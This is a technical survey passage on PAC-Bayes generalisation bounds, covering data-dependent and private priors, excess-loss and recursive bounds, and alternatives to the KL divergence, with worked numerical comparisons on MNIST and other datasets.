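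The learner starts from zero weights and passes once over 100 examples. At step t it adds the t-th input, multiplied by its label and by a step size of 1/t, to the weights. At the end it adds Gaussian noise of small variance κ to the weights in the noise directions, so that the posterior has some spread.

In the signal directions the weights are the same on every sample, because multiplying by the label cancels the label in the input, so the oracle prior matches them exactly. In the noise directions the weights are a weighted sum of the random numbers in that sample. The oracle prior has to be wide enough to cover every value this sum might have taken, while the posterior is only as wide as the added noise. If v is the variance of the sum in each direction, the average divergence is (1,000/2) × log(1 + v/κ), so even a small mismatch in each direction adds up over the 1,000 noise directions.

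With delta = 0.05, they report that the average linear bound under the oracle prior is at least about 1.1, even at the best beta. Under a prior that also depends on the first 24 examples, it is at most about 0.15. (The paper prints κ = 4, which gives a lower limit of only about 0.3. With κ = 1 the formula gives 1.06, so the printed value is probably a slip.)

This gap arises because the step size decreases. Example t contributes to v in proportion to 1/t², so the first example supplies 61% of the variance and the first 24 supply 98%. If the prior depends on those 24 examples, its centre already includes nearly all of the accumulated noise, and 76 examples remain for computing the bound. The classifier makes almost no errors on those 76, so the bias is negligible.

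With a constant step size, the first 24 examples would supply only 24% of the variance. All examples would play the same role, so any 24 would be as good as a random 24, and the split would give a worse bound than the oracle prior. The example proves that a good bound can require data even when the distribution is known, but only for learners that treat examples unequally.

### Neural networks on MNIST

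Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks, may be such a learner. It adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and the early batches strongly influence the final weights. To test this, Dziugaite and colleagues trained each network twice from the same random starting weights. One run used all the training data, and the other used only the first part, with the same batches in the same order until that part ran out. They centred a Gaussian prior on the weights from the partial run and a Gaussian posterior on the weights from the full run, then computed the bound on the data left out of the partial run.

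When the widths of the Gaussian prior and posterior are fixed, the bound depends on the squared distance between their centres divided by the number of examples not used to choose the prior. The best share of data to use for the prior varied with the network and the dataset. It was above 20% for one network on MNIST and between zero and 10% for another. The best share was smaller with larger batches.

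They also estimated the oracle priors by filling in the data missing from the partial run with fresh examples from the same distribution. This improved the prior's centre when the partial run had little data, but gave almost no benefit once it had 40% of the training set.

Their best bound for MNIST was about 11%, with delta = 0.05, compared with 46% for the best earlier bound on a network trained by SGD. The two are not directly comparable, because the 46% came from a compression bound whose prior used no MNIST data. Runs that continued to a lower training error had looser bounds, probably because the extra training moved the weights in ways that could not be predicted from the prior.

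They also trained networks to minimise the bound directly. For a network with 837,610 weights, a prior centred on the random starting weights gave a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. A prior trained on 70% of the data gave a test error of 2.2% and a bound of 3.1%. They also tested CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. The best bound was about 23%, for a predictor with a test error of about 20%. Ordinary training of the same network gave a test error of about 16%.

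In these direct runs, the bound kept improving until about 90% of the data was used to train the prior. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, tested six datasets and concluded that the best share of data for the prior may depend on the dataset. They got promising results by holding out a small part of the prior's data to check the prior during training.

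### Priors defined by the unknown distribution

A learner can avoid the split by using a prior that depends on the data distribution and not on the sample. One example is Catoni's localised prior, whose density here is proportional to p(h) × exp(-τ R(h)). To get a computable bound from it, the learner needs only an upper limit on the divergence between the posterior and the prior. Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor found such a limit in 2013 for the Gibbs posterior that uses the same τ but has r(h) in place of R(h).

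Write P for the prior and Q for the posterior. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework*, show that

KL(Q||P) ≤ τ [R(Q) - r(Q)] - τ [R(P) - r(P)].

The square-root bound limits both brackets. With L = log(2 sqrt(n)/delta), the gap for Q is at most sqrt((KL(Q||P) + L)/(2n)), and the gap for P, whose divergence from itself is zero, is at most sqrt(L/(2n)). Solving for the divergence gives

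KL(Q||P) ≤ τ²/(2n) + τ sqrt(2L/n).

The right side contains only known quantities, and all n examples stay in the denominator. The penalty depends on τ, which controls how strongly the posterior favours predictors with low training error. With n = 60,000, delta = 0.05 and no training errors, the kl bound is 0.7% at τ = 6,000, 40% at τ = 60,000 and 87% at τ = 120,000.

This limit has to hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, showed why that makes it loose. On MNIST with random labels, their network began to overfit heavily once τ exceeded the number of training examples, and the Lever bound rose at the same point, as it must to remain valid. With the true labels, test error kept improving at larger τ, but the bound still became vacuous because it depends on the data only through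 the training error.

Ujváry's experiments, described earlier, support the same conclusion. With τ = n on the ten MNIST digits, the estimated divergence from an ordinary Gaussian prior was 0.033 per example. The worst-case Lever limit at that τ is 0.52, more than fifteen times the divergence it was meant to avoid.

Oneto and colleagues tightened the limit slightly. Because P does not depend on the sample, they could bound P's gap with Hoeffding's inequality instead of the square-root bound, which turns one of the two L terms into log(1/delta). They also let the learner choose τ after seeing the data, from a grid with between sqrt(n) and 2 sqrt(n) values. At n = 100, the grid adds at most log 20 = 3.0 to the logarithms. On an artificial problem with up to 200 points, they judged the loss from tuning to be negligible.

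Parrado-Hernández and colleagues used a simpler distribution-dependent prior for support vector machines, centred on a multiple of the average of label times input over the whole distribution. The learner knows only the sample average, but with high probability the two averages differ by at most ρ(2 + sqrt(2 log(2/delta)))/sqrt(n), where ρ is the largest length of an input. The bound multiplies this limit by the chosen multiple and adds the result to the distance between the posterior's centre and the same multiple of the sample average.

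With 614 training examples, delta = 0.01 and inputs of length 1, the addition is 0.21 for a multiple of 1. On the Pima data, where the split had failed, this prior lowered the bound from 39.0% to 35.2%, still just above the error of always guessing the more common class. On the digits, the spam data and Ringnorm, this prior did worse than the split.

### Priors chosen privately

Dziugaite and Roy let the whole sample choose the prior but limited how much any one example could affect the choice. They used differential privacy, a concept from data protection. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). If ε is small, the prior reflects the general pattern of the data and hardly any individual example, so it behaves almost as if it were independent of the sample. The bound becomes

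kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + log(4 sqrt(n)/delta)]/n + ε²/2 + ε sqrt(log(4/delta)/(2n)).

For ε = 0.1, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 0.0056, as much as a divergence of 336 would add. For ε = 1 they come to 0.51, which makes almost any bound useless.

One way to choose the prior privately is to draw its centre from a Gibbs distribution with parameter τ. For losses between 0 and 1, this is private with ε = 2τ/n, so ε = 0.1 allows τ = 3,000 when n = 60,000 but only τ = 2.5 when n = 50. Relative to the starting distribution, τ = 2.5 makes a perfect predictor only 3.5 times as likely as one that is wrong half the time. A small sample can therefore do very little to improve a private prior.

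Drawing exactly from a Gibbs distribution over network weights is also infeasible. Dziugaite and Roy approximated it with a version of gradient descent that adds random noise at every step. They proved that the bound still holds, with extra terms, if the resulting weights are close enough to truly private ones, but they could not check this in their experiments. For MNIST, they chose the prior with τ = 1,000 and then trained the posterior with several larger values of τ.

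| τ for the posterior | Test error | Private-prior bound | Lever bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |

The private prior did better because its bound uses the actual divergence, which is smaller when the data are easy. Still, its bound tripled while the test error halved, so the learner with the best guarantee was the least accurate. Avoiding the data split also gave much looser bounds than the split later achieved on MNIST.

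### Does the bound explain anything?

The split gives much lower bounds, but critics doubt that these help much in understanding learning. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, computed bounds for neural networks with and without data in the prior. Using data cut the error bound from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

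They then found that when the prior was trained on part of the data, the divergence was close to zero, so the posterior was nearly the same predictor as the prior. The PAC-Bayes bound was then little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to the prior's error on the remaining data, which is an ordinary validation error. When they applied Hoeffding's inequality directly to a network trained on a small part of the data, the result matched or beat published PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors. They argue that such a bound shows that the prior already had a low validation error, but does not explain why training produced a good prior.

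In 2025, Picard-Weibel and colleagues similarly observed that published bounds of this kind usually come close to the guarantee from training on the prior's data and testing on the rest. Tight bounds also tend to need a narrow Gaussian prior, which forces the posterior to stay near it. They called the result an unduly complex way to get a test bound that is not the tightest available.

Dziugaite and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They agreed that a held-out test only certifies that a classifier generalises, but in their bound the posterior depends on the whole sample, and the divergence measures how far the last n - m examples moved it from the prior. They suggested that this could support an explanation based on stability, meaning that the learner's output changes little when part of its data changes, but they did not develop one. Such an explanation would still not cover what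 the network learned from the data used to build the prior, which could be 70% of the sample.

Some researchers also still use priors that depend on none of the training data, because they want bounds that help explain generalisation. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, chose compression bounds partly because a validation bound depends only on the held-out error and the sample size, so it gives little insight into which properties of a model are associated with good generalisation. But they start from a pretrained language model, and their bounds don't explain what that model learned during pretraining.

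Someone who wants a guarantee can reply that a certificate needs only to be valid and tight. The critics do not dispute that the split produces valid bounds. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call the aim "self-certified learning", which uses all the data both to train the predictor and to certify it. Judged by validity and tightness, the split should be compared with a test-set bound on the prior, and it is worthwhile only if the posterior improves on the prior by enough to outweigh the divergence and the log term.

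Suppose a prior's central classifier makes 10% errors on 1,000 examples that were not used to choose the prior. At delta = 0.05, the binomial tail bound on its risk is 11.7%. If training on those examples as well gives a posterior with an empirical risk of 5%, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is lower than 11.7% as long as the divergence is below about 20. Even with a divergence of zero, the empirical risk has to fall to about 8% before the PAC-Bayes bound is lower, because the log term outweighs any smaller improvement. When the divergence is close to zero, as in the cases that Lotfi and colleagues examined, the last examples have barely changed the predictor, and the learner would get a tighter guarantee by using them to test the prior's central classifier.

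## Can the data spent on the prior be used again?

After a split, the examples used to build the prior affect the bound only by bringing the prior closer to the posterior. Two priors equally close to the posterior give the same bound, even if one was built from ten examples and the other from ten thousand. Seldin compares this to a leak, because each time a learner turns a posterior into the prior for the next batch, the information about how well-tested that distribution was is lost. After ten updates, the bound's denominator still includes only the last batch.

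### Bounding the difference from a reference predictor

The examples that build the prior can also train an ordinary predictor h* at no extra cost in data. Mhammedi and colleagues used h* as a reference and wrote the posterior's risk as

R(Q) = [R(Q) - R(h*)] + R(h*).

Because h* is a single predictor chosen without the remaining examples, we can use them to bound R(h*) with a test-set bound, which has no KL term. The KL term appears only in the bound on the first bracket, the average excess loss. On each example, the excess loss is 1 if the posterior's predictor errs and h* does not, -1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. If the two make mostly the same mistakes, the excess loss is nearly always 0, so its variance is small, even when both err often because the labels are noisy.

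Bounding the excess loss over h* only helps with an inequality that gets tighter when the variance is small, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound doesn't. Suppose 1,000 examples remain after the split, the divergence is 20 and delta is 0.05. The posterior errs on 30% of the examples and h* on 30.5%. On 1.5% of the examples only the posterior errs, and on 2% only h* does, so the average excess loss is -0.5%. The kl bound needs losses between 0 and 1, so we have to rescale the excess loss from the range -1 to 1, which turns 0 into one half and the average into 0.4975. The kl bound is loosest near one half, so it limits the excess loss only to 22.8%, although the two predictors differ on just 3.5% of the examples.

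Mhammedi and colleagues therefore proved an "un-expected Bernstein" inequality. Bernstein's classical inequality contains the expected value of X², which the learner doesn't know. The new one takes X² out of the expectation, so the learner can compute it from the sample. For a loss X that is at most 1, and any η between 0 and 1, let c = (-log(1 - η) - η)/η. Then

average of exp(η(E[X] - X) - ηcX²) ≤ 1.

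The proof rests on a known fact, that exp(-ηX - ηcX²) ≤ 1 - ηX for every X up to 1. Averaging both sides gives at most 1 - ηE[X], which is at most exp(-ηE[X]), and multiplying through by exp(ηE[X]) gives the result. Since the moment is at most 1 for each example, it is at most 1 for all of them together. The change-of-measure proof then gives, for N examples and all Q simultaneously,

average excess loss ≤ empirical excess loss + c × (average squared excess loss) + [KL(Q||P) + log(1/delta)]/(ηN).

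For losses of 0 or 1, the average squared excess loss is the share of examples on which exactly one of the two predictors errs. The learner has to fix η before seeing the data, or choose it from a preset grid and accept a looser bound, as with lambda in Catoni's bound.

*Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (Wu and Seldin, 2022) keeps the kl function by splitting the excess loss into a positive part, which is 1 when only the posterior errs, and a negative part, which is 1 when only h* errs. Each part takes only two values, and kl is nearly exact in that case. An upper kl bound on the positive part and a lower kl bound on the negative part then limit their difference. In the example, the positive part is at most 6.4% and the negative part is at least 0.2%.

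The table completes the example. Half of delta goes to the 33.5% binomial tail bound on h*, and the other half goes to the bound on the excess loss.

| Method | Limit on excess loss | Limit on the posterior's risk |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl on the posterior directly | none needed | 41.3% |
| Excess loss, plain kl | 22.8% | 56.2% |
| Excess loss, un-expected Bernstein (grid of four values) | 5.9% | 39.3% |
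| Excess loss, split-kl | 6.2% | 39.7% |

The saving of about two percentage points depends on the noise. If the posterior and h* err on 10% and 10.5% of the examples respectively and everything else stays the same, the direct kl bound and the un-expected Bernstein route both give 18.4%, and split-kl gives 18.8%. The kl bound is already tight at low error rates, so the other two methods have little room to improve on it.

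### Using both halves

Mhammedi and colleagues also used the split in both directions. The first half of the data trains a prior P1 and a reference h1, and the second half trains P2 and h2. The learner then picks one posterior Q using all the data. The second half tests the excess loss of Q over h1, with P1 as the prior, and the first half tests its excess loss over h2, with P2 as the prior. Averaging the two gives

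R(Q) = ½[R(Q) - R(h1)] + ½[R(Q) - R(h2)] + ½[R(h1) + R(h2)].

Every example is now used for training in one direction and testing in the other. The divergence still adds as much to the bound, however, because each half's KL term is still divided by n/2. In the earlier case with n = 2,000, the plain split gave 2.7% with a divergence of 20, and the two-way version gives the same if both divergences are 20. But the empirical quantities now come from the whole sample, so the result depends less on which examples landed in which half.

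Their experiments used logistic regression with Gaussian posteriors and delta = 0.05. On artificial data with noisy labels, 10 or 50 dimensions and 800 to 8,000 examples, their bound was consistently lower than the older ones. The table compares it with the PAC-Bayes-kl bound on eight standard datasets.

| Dataset (training examples) | Test error | Mhammedi and colleagues | PAC-Bayes-kl |
|---|---|---|---|
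| Haberman (244) | 27.2% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Breast cancer (560) | 6.8% | 18.5% | 15.9% |
| Tic-tac-toe (766) | 4.6% | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| Banknote (1,098) | 5.8% | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| Chess endgames (2,556) | 4.4% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Spambase (3,680) | 17.3% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Mushroom (6,500) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Adult (24,130) | 16.8% | 19.5% | 23.4% |

The new bound was not the tightest on the two smallest datasets, and on Haberman it exceeded 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. Mhammedi and colleagues attribute this to instability. With 122 examples in each half, the two reference predictors can differ substantially from the one trained on all the data, so the squared excess loss may not be small. When the learner is stable and the Bernstein condition holds, the term containing the divergence shrinks faster than 1/sqrt(n). The term for the reference predictors still shrinks like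 1/sqrt(n) unless they make almost no errors, but it is not multiplied by the divergence.

The comparison also favours the new bound because that bound uses priors built from data, while the PAC-Bayes-kl column uses a prior centred on zero. When Wu and Seldin repeated the linear-classifier experiments with a data-built prior for the kl bound as well, the kl, un-expected Bernstein and split-kl bounds came out about the same. They attribute this to the good prior, which makes the divergence so small that a fast rate differs little from a slow one. Most of the improvement in the table therefore probably comes from the priors and not from the excess loss.

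### Cross-bounding for majority votes

The same two-way idea, called cross-bounding, has become a common way to certify majority votes, in which many weak predictors cast weighted votes. The predictors usually have to be learned, and a prior over predictors learned from the test data would be invalid. In Leblanc and Germain (2025), *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, the predictors are 200 decision trees, 100 trained on each half of the data. Each half is then used to set the weights and compute the empirical risk for the trees trained on the other half. Leblanc and Germain credit the certificate to Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues, who published it in 2021.

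Leblanc and Germain wanted a guarantee for one fixed weighted vote instead of a tree drawn at random. The vote errs only if trees holding at least half of the weight err, so its risk is at most twice that of a tree drawn at random according to the weights. They reduce this factor of two when the weights can't be split into two equal halves. If one tree holds 60% of the weight, the vote errs only if trees holding at least 60% of the weight err, and the factor falls to 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

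On a dataset of sensor readings, the method gave an error bound of 1.4%, with a test error of 0.4%. On MNIST, its tightest bound was 23.6%, for a vote with a test error of 22.6%. Another choice of posterior gave a vote with a test error of 4.3%, but a bound of 31.3%. After training, the method removes small weights and enlarges large ones as long as this lowers the bound. As a result, the vote with the tightest bound probably relied on a few trees and had little of the accuracy that comes from averaging many.

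*On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) starts from a posterior over the vote's weights, then draws one set of weights for each half's vote and keeps it. One of its bounds replaces the KL divergence with log(q/p), the log ratio of posterior to prior density, at the weights drawn. The cross-bounding version bounds an average of the two votes' risks, in proportions fixed beforehand. With equal proportions, it does not certify either vote alone, and each vote's penalty is still divided by the size of only one half.

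### Carrying the prior's bound forward

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, replaced the reference predictor with the prior itself. Let P0 be a prior that uses no data, let P1 be the distribution trained on the first part of the data, S1, and let S2 be the rest. For any number γ,

R(Q) = [R(Q) - γ R(P1)] + γ R(P1).

The last term, like R(Q), is the risk of a randomised predictor, so an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies to it, with P1 as the posterior and P0 as the prior. A posterior may depend on all the data, so the learner can measure P1's empirical risk on all n examples and divide by n, even though P1 was trained on S1. The errors on S1 will look too low, but the KL(P1||P0) term accounts for that. A reference predictor h* can be tested only on S2, because its test-set bound has no KL term to account for overfitting.

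P1 is a valid prior for S2, so the learner can use S2 to bound the first bracket, with a KL(Q||P1) term in the bound. This bound requires that γ not depend on S2. If the learner tried many values on S2 and kept the best, the choice would partly reflect chance, and the empirical bracket would underestimate the true one. The learner can fix γ in advance, choose it using S1, or try a grid of values on S2 and take a union bound over the grid.

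To estimate the bracket, Wu and colleagues draw a predictor from P1 for each example in S2 and subtract γ times its loss from the loss of the posterior's predictor. With γ = ½ there are four possible results: -½ if only P1's predictor errs, 0 if neither errs, ½ if both err and 1 if only the posterior's does. The plain kl bound would again waste the small variance, and the original split-kl handles only three values exactly. Wu and colleagues generalised it by writing the result as

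-½ + ½ × [(result ≥ 0) + (result ≥ ½) + (result ≥ 1)],

where each round bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. They put a kl bound on each of the three, which costs an extra log 3 in the log term.

γ sets how much of the earlier bound carries over into the new one. At γ = 0 the method is the plain split with a slightly larger log term, and at γ = 1 the prior's whole bound carries over, including its slack. For γ in between, the new bound is lower than the old one only if the bound on the first bracket is below (1 - γ) times the old bound. The learner can also split S1 again and bound R(P1) in the same way. With γ = ½ and eight stages, the first stage's bound is multiplied by 1/128 in the final bound.

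### A two-stage example

Wu and colleagues ran two stages on MNIST, with 30,000 digits in each part and γ = ½. In the first stage, KL(P1||P0) was 0.024 per example over all 60,000 digits, and the bound on P1's risk was 37.0%. In the second stage, KL(Q||P1) was 0.024 per example over the 30,000 digits in S2. The first bracket had an empirical value of 1.3% and an upper bound of 13.6%. The final bound on Q's risk is therefore 13.6% + ½ × 37.0% = 32.1%, compared with a test error of 13.9%.

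The plain split, with P1 as the prior and S2 as the test data, gives a tighter bound than the recursion for the same pair of distributions. Q errs on about 14% of S2, as inferred from the paper's figures. With a divergence of 0.024 per example, the kl bound is about 24%, including an allowance for estimating the empirical risk by sampling. The recursion is 8 percentage points looser, mainly because it includes half of the slack in the first stage, where the bound was 37.0% and the test error 25.4%.

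### What the experiments found

The full experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, an equally large set of clothing images. Every method that used γ fixed it at ½, and all bounds hold with probability 0.965. With more than two stages, the parts of the data grow geometrically. With eight stages, for example, the first part has 469 images and the last has 30,000, so a little data moves the distribution to a good region and most of the data remains for testing it.

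| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion test error | Fashion bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior without data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Plain split in half | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Split and excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

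Over the eight stages on MNIST, the bound fell from 61.2% to 15.8%. The divergence per example rose from 0.009 to a peak of 0.031 at the second stage, then fell to 0.0006 by the last. Wu and colleagues conclude that the recursion clearly outperforms earlier methods.

The table compares training procedures as well as bounds, though. The plain split did badly because its posterior barely moved from a poor prior and still misclassified more than a third of the images. The calculation that gave 24% above also reproduces the plain split's 40.8%, so the formula did not cause the poor result. Training in stages produced a much better prior. When the plain split bound is applied to the last prior and posterior of the eight-stage run, it is about 12% on MNIST and 20% on Fashion-MNIST, which is tighter than the recursion's 15.8% and 24.2%.

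All of these figures are also far from the best available. In the excess-loss method, the reference predictor was an ordinary network trained on half of the images. The other half gave upper bounds on its error of 2.9% on MNIST and 14.5% on Fashion-MNIST. The plain split of Dziugaite and colleagues had already reached 3.1% on MNIST.

The recursion has a clearer advantage when the last batch is small. Suppose 20,000 noisy examples produce a distribution P1 with a divergence of 20 from P0, and 1,000 more arrive. P1 errs on 31% of all 21,000 examples. The updated posterior Q errs on 30% of the new ones and has a divergence of 20 from P1. The two disagree as Q and h* did in the earlier example, except that P1 alone errs on 2.5%. The plain split can use only the 1,000 new examples and gives a bound of 41.3%. The recursion with γ = 1 bounds the error of P1 at 33.5% and the difference at 6.1%, for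 a total of 39.6%. Keeping P1 would give a lower certificate than updating to Q, because 1,000 examples are too few to show a one-point improvement in error.

With very small samples, the extra log terms dominate the bound. For 30 examples with no errors and no divergence, the kl bound at delta = 0.05 is 16.4% on all the data and 28.5% after an even split. The two-stage recursion with γ = ½ gives 45.8%. Wu and colleagues tested only datasets with 60,000 training images and left the choice of γ and of the split for later work.

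## Does replacing the KL divergence give tighter bounds?

Data splitting, reference predictors and recursion are all meant to shrink the KL term or reduce its effect on the bound. Other researchers have replaced the KL divergence itself, for several reasons.

The KL divergence is infinite whenever the posterior gives some probability to a set of predictors that had none under the prior. It also ignores how similar two predictors are, so a posterior fixed on the weight 0.501 has an infinite divergence from a prior fixed on 0.500, even if the two weights give the same answer on every example. The divergence can also be large when the two distributions barely differ. If the posterior moves 1% of its probability to a predictor whose prior probability was exp(-10,000), the divergence is about 100.

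### The general recipe

Let x = q/p be the ratio of posterior to prior density. The average of a function φ under Q equals the average of x × φ under P, so a change of measure has to separate x from φ. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and let f*(y) be the largest value of xy - f(x) over all x. Then xy ≤ f(x) + f*(y) by definition, and averaging under P gives

average under Q of φ ≤ D_f(Q||P) + average under P of f*(φ).

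Here D_f(Q||P), the average of f(x) under P, is an f-divergence. The KL divergence is the case f(x) = x log x. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) derives such inequalities for many choices of f, sometimes tightening them using the fact that x averages to 1 under P.

| Divergence | f(x) | Added to the divergence |
|---|---|---|
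| KL | x log x | log of the average of exp(φ) |
| Chi-squared | (x - 1)² | average of φ, plus a quarter of its variance |
| Total variation | \|x - 1\|/2 | average of φ, for φ between 0 and 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | (sqrt(x) - 1)² | average of φ/(1 - φ), for φ below 1 |

KL bounds require the exponential average of the loss gap to be finite, while chi-squared bounds require only a finite variance. But chi-squared grows much faster than KL as the posterior moves away from the prior.

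To compare the bounds, suppose a predictor has two weights, each with 1,000 possible values spaced 0.005 apart, giving a million predictors. The prior and posterior are Gaussians on this grid with the same standard deviation σ and centres 0.3 apart. If k = 0.3/σ is the number of standard deviations between the centres, the KL divergence is k²/2 and the chi-squared divergence is exp(k²) - 1.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 |
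|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.5 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1 | 9 | 900 |
| Chi-squared | 1.7 | 8,102 | about 10^391 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Wasserstein | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order α is D_α(Q||P) = log(average under P of x^α)/(α - 1). In 2016, Bégin, Germain and their co-authors built PAC-Bayes bounds on it. For α above 1 and φ ≥ 0, Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product by averages of powers of its factors, gives

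α/(α - 1) × log(average under Q of φ) ≤ D_α(Q||P) + log(average under P of φ^(α/(α - 1))).

If φ = exp(n Δ(r(h), R(h)) (α - 1)/α), Jensen's inequality turns the Rényi inequality into the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound with D_α in place of KL. But D_α is never smaller than KL when α is above 1, so the bound on the average risk never improves. When α is below 1, D_α is never larger than KL, but Hölder's inequality reverses and gives no upper bound. The Rényi inequality is more useful when φ is a power of the gap, because it then doesn't need an exponential average. At α = 2, this is the same as a chi-squared bound, since D_2 = log(1 + chi-squared).

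### Chi-squared and the cost of confidence

Let φ be the size of the gap between R(h) and r(h). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average under Q is at most sqrt((1 + χ²) × average under P of φ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For losses between 0 and 1, φ² averages at most 1/(4n) over samples. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 - delta, for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + sqrt((1 + χ²)/(4 n delta)).

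This bound contains 1/delta where the KL bound has log(1/delta). With n = 1,000 and σ = 0.3, it allows a gap of 11.7 percentage points at delta = 0.05 and 82 points at delta = 0.001. The square-root KL bound allows 6.2 and 7.6 points at the same values of delta.

The chi-squared bound can be tighter than the square-root KL bound when the confidence level is low and the posterior is close to the prior. With 30 examples, delta = 0.2 and Q = P, the chi-squared bound allows a gap of 20.4 percentage points between true and training error, compared with 25.8 for the square-root KL bound. It is also useful for unbounded losses, whose exponential moments may be infinite. Alquier and Guedj used it for such losses in 2018, accepting the 1/delta dependence.

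Ohnishi and Honorio sought better dependence on delta for bounded losses, with a gap of order (χ²)^(1/4) × sqrt(log(1/delta)/n). An explicit bound of this kind, with an extra log term, follows from applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the squared gap and using the same exponential moment as the KL proof:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (1 + χ²)^(1/4) × sqrt(log(e + 2 sqrt(n)/delta)/(2n)).

This chi-squared bound is never tighter than the square-root KL bound at any usual confidence level. The KL bound adds KL to L = log(2 sqrt(n)/delta), whereas the chi-squared bound multiplies L, or a slightly larger term, by sqrt(1 + χ²), which is at least 1 + KL/2. The product is at least as large as the sum whenever L is at least 2, and L is already 5.4 for n = 30 and delta = 0.05.

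### Total variation

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of predictors. It never exceeds 1, even when P and Q do not overlap. *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit, Moran and colleagues, 2022) replaces KL with TV and similar distances.

An integral probability metric is the largest difference between a function's averages under P and Q, over a chosen family of functions. If the family contains the squared generalisation gap multiplied by 2(n - 1), then the average of this quantity under Q is at most its average under P plus the metric. This inequality replaces the Donsker-Varadhan step, and the rest of the proof stays nearly the same. For the family of functions between 0 and M, the metric is M times the total variation distance.

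The proof therefore needs a limit on the gap of every predictor at once. Such a limit is a uniform-convergence bound. If every gap is at most u with probability at least 1 - delta/2, then with probability at least 1 - delta, for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + sqrt(u² TV + log(2n/delta)/(2(n - 1))).

For a million predictors, the union bound gives u² = log(4 × 1,000,000/delta)/(2n), so the bound has no KL term but again depends on the number of predictors. For Alquier's network with a million binary weights and 10,000 images, the bound falls below 1 only if TV is below 0.03, so the posterior would have to share at least 97% of its probability with the prior.

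### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn P into Q. For two Gaussians of equal width, it is the distance between their centres, whatever the width. Amit and colleagues obtain it by the same method, using functions with limited slope. The squared gap must then change slowly as the weights move, and its maximum slope must be of order 1/n for the bound to shrink at the usual rate. Classifiers' error rates generally fail this condition, because a tiny change in a weight can change an answer.

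For a finite number M of predictors, and a loss that changes by at most G times the distance between them, their bound is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + sqrt(8 G log(4M/delta) W/n + log(2n/delta)/(2(n - 1))),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, that each bound allows for the Gaussian pair with n = 1,000, delta = 0.05 and G = 1.

| Bound | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 |
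|---|---|---|---|
| KL, square-root form | 6.2 | 7.6 | 47.8 |
| Rényi, order 2, exponential form | 6.4 | 9.0 | 67.4 |
| Chi-squared, 1/delta | 11.7 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Chi-squared, log(1/delta) | 7.7 | 56.7 | over 100 |
| Total variation | 9.4 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Wasserstein | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Union bound over all predictors | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

KL gives the tightest bound for the two wider pairs. For the narrowest pair, total variation and Wasserstein give much tighter bounds than KL, but the union bound, which uses no prior, is tighter still. Here, replacing KL reduces the looseness caused by a badly placed prior, but it doesn't make the prior useful.

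Total variation gives a tighter bound when the posterior moves only part of its probability away from the prior. Suppose at σ = 0.01 the posterior leaves 90% of its probability on the prior and moves 10% to the Gaussian 0.3 away. The KL divergence is about 45 and the total variation is 0.1. The total variation bound is then 7.9 points, compared with 16.1 for the KL bound and 9.2 for the union bound.

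The Wasserstein bound needs a posterior that is narrow and close to the prior. If the prior and posterior are single predictors 0.01 apart, the KL divergence is infinite, while the Wasserstein bound allows a gap of 8.2 points. A simpler argument lowers this to 5.9 points. R and r each change by at most the distance moved, so the gap of Q is at most the gap of P plus 2W, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap of P. But the 2W term does not shrink with n, so this argument suits only priors already very near the posterior. At a distance of 0.3, it allows a gap of 64 points.

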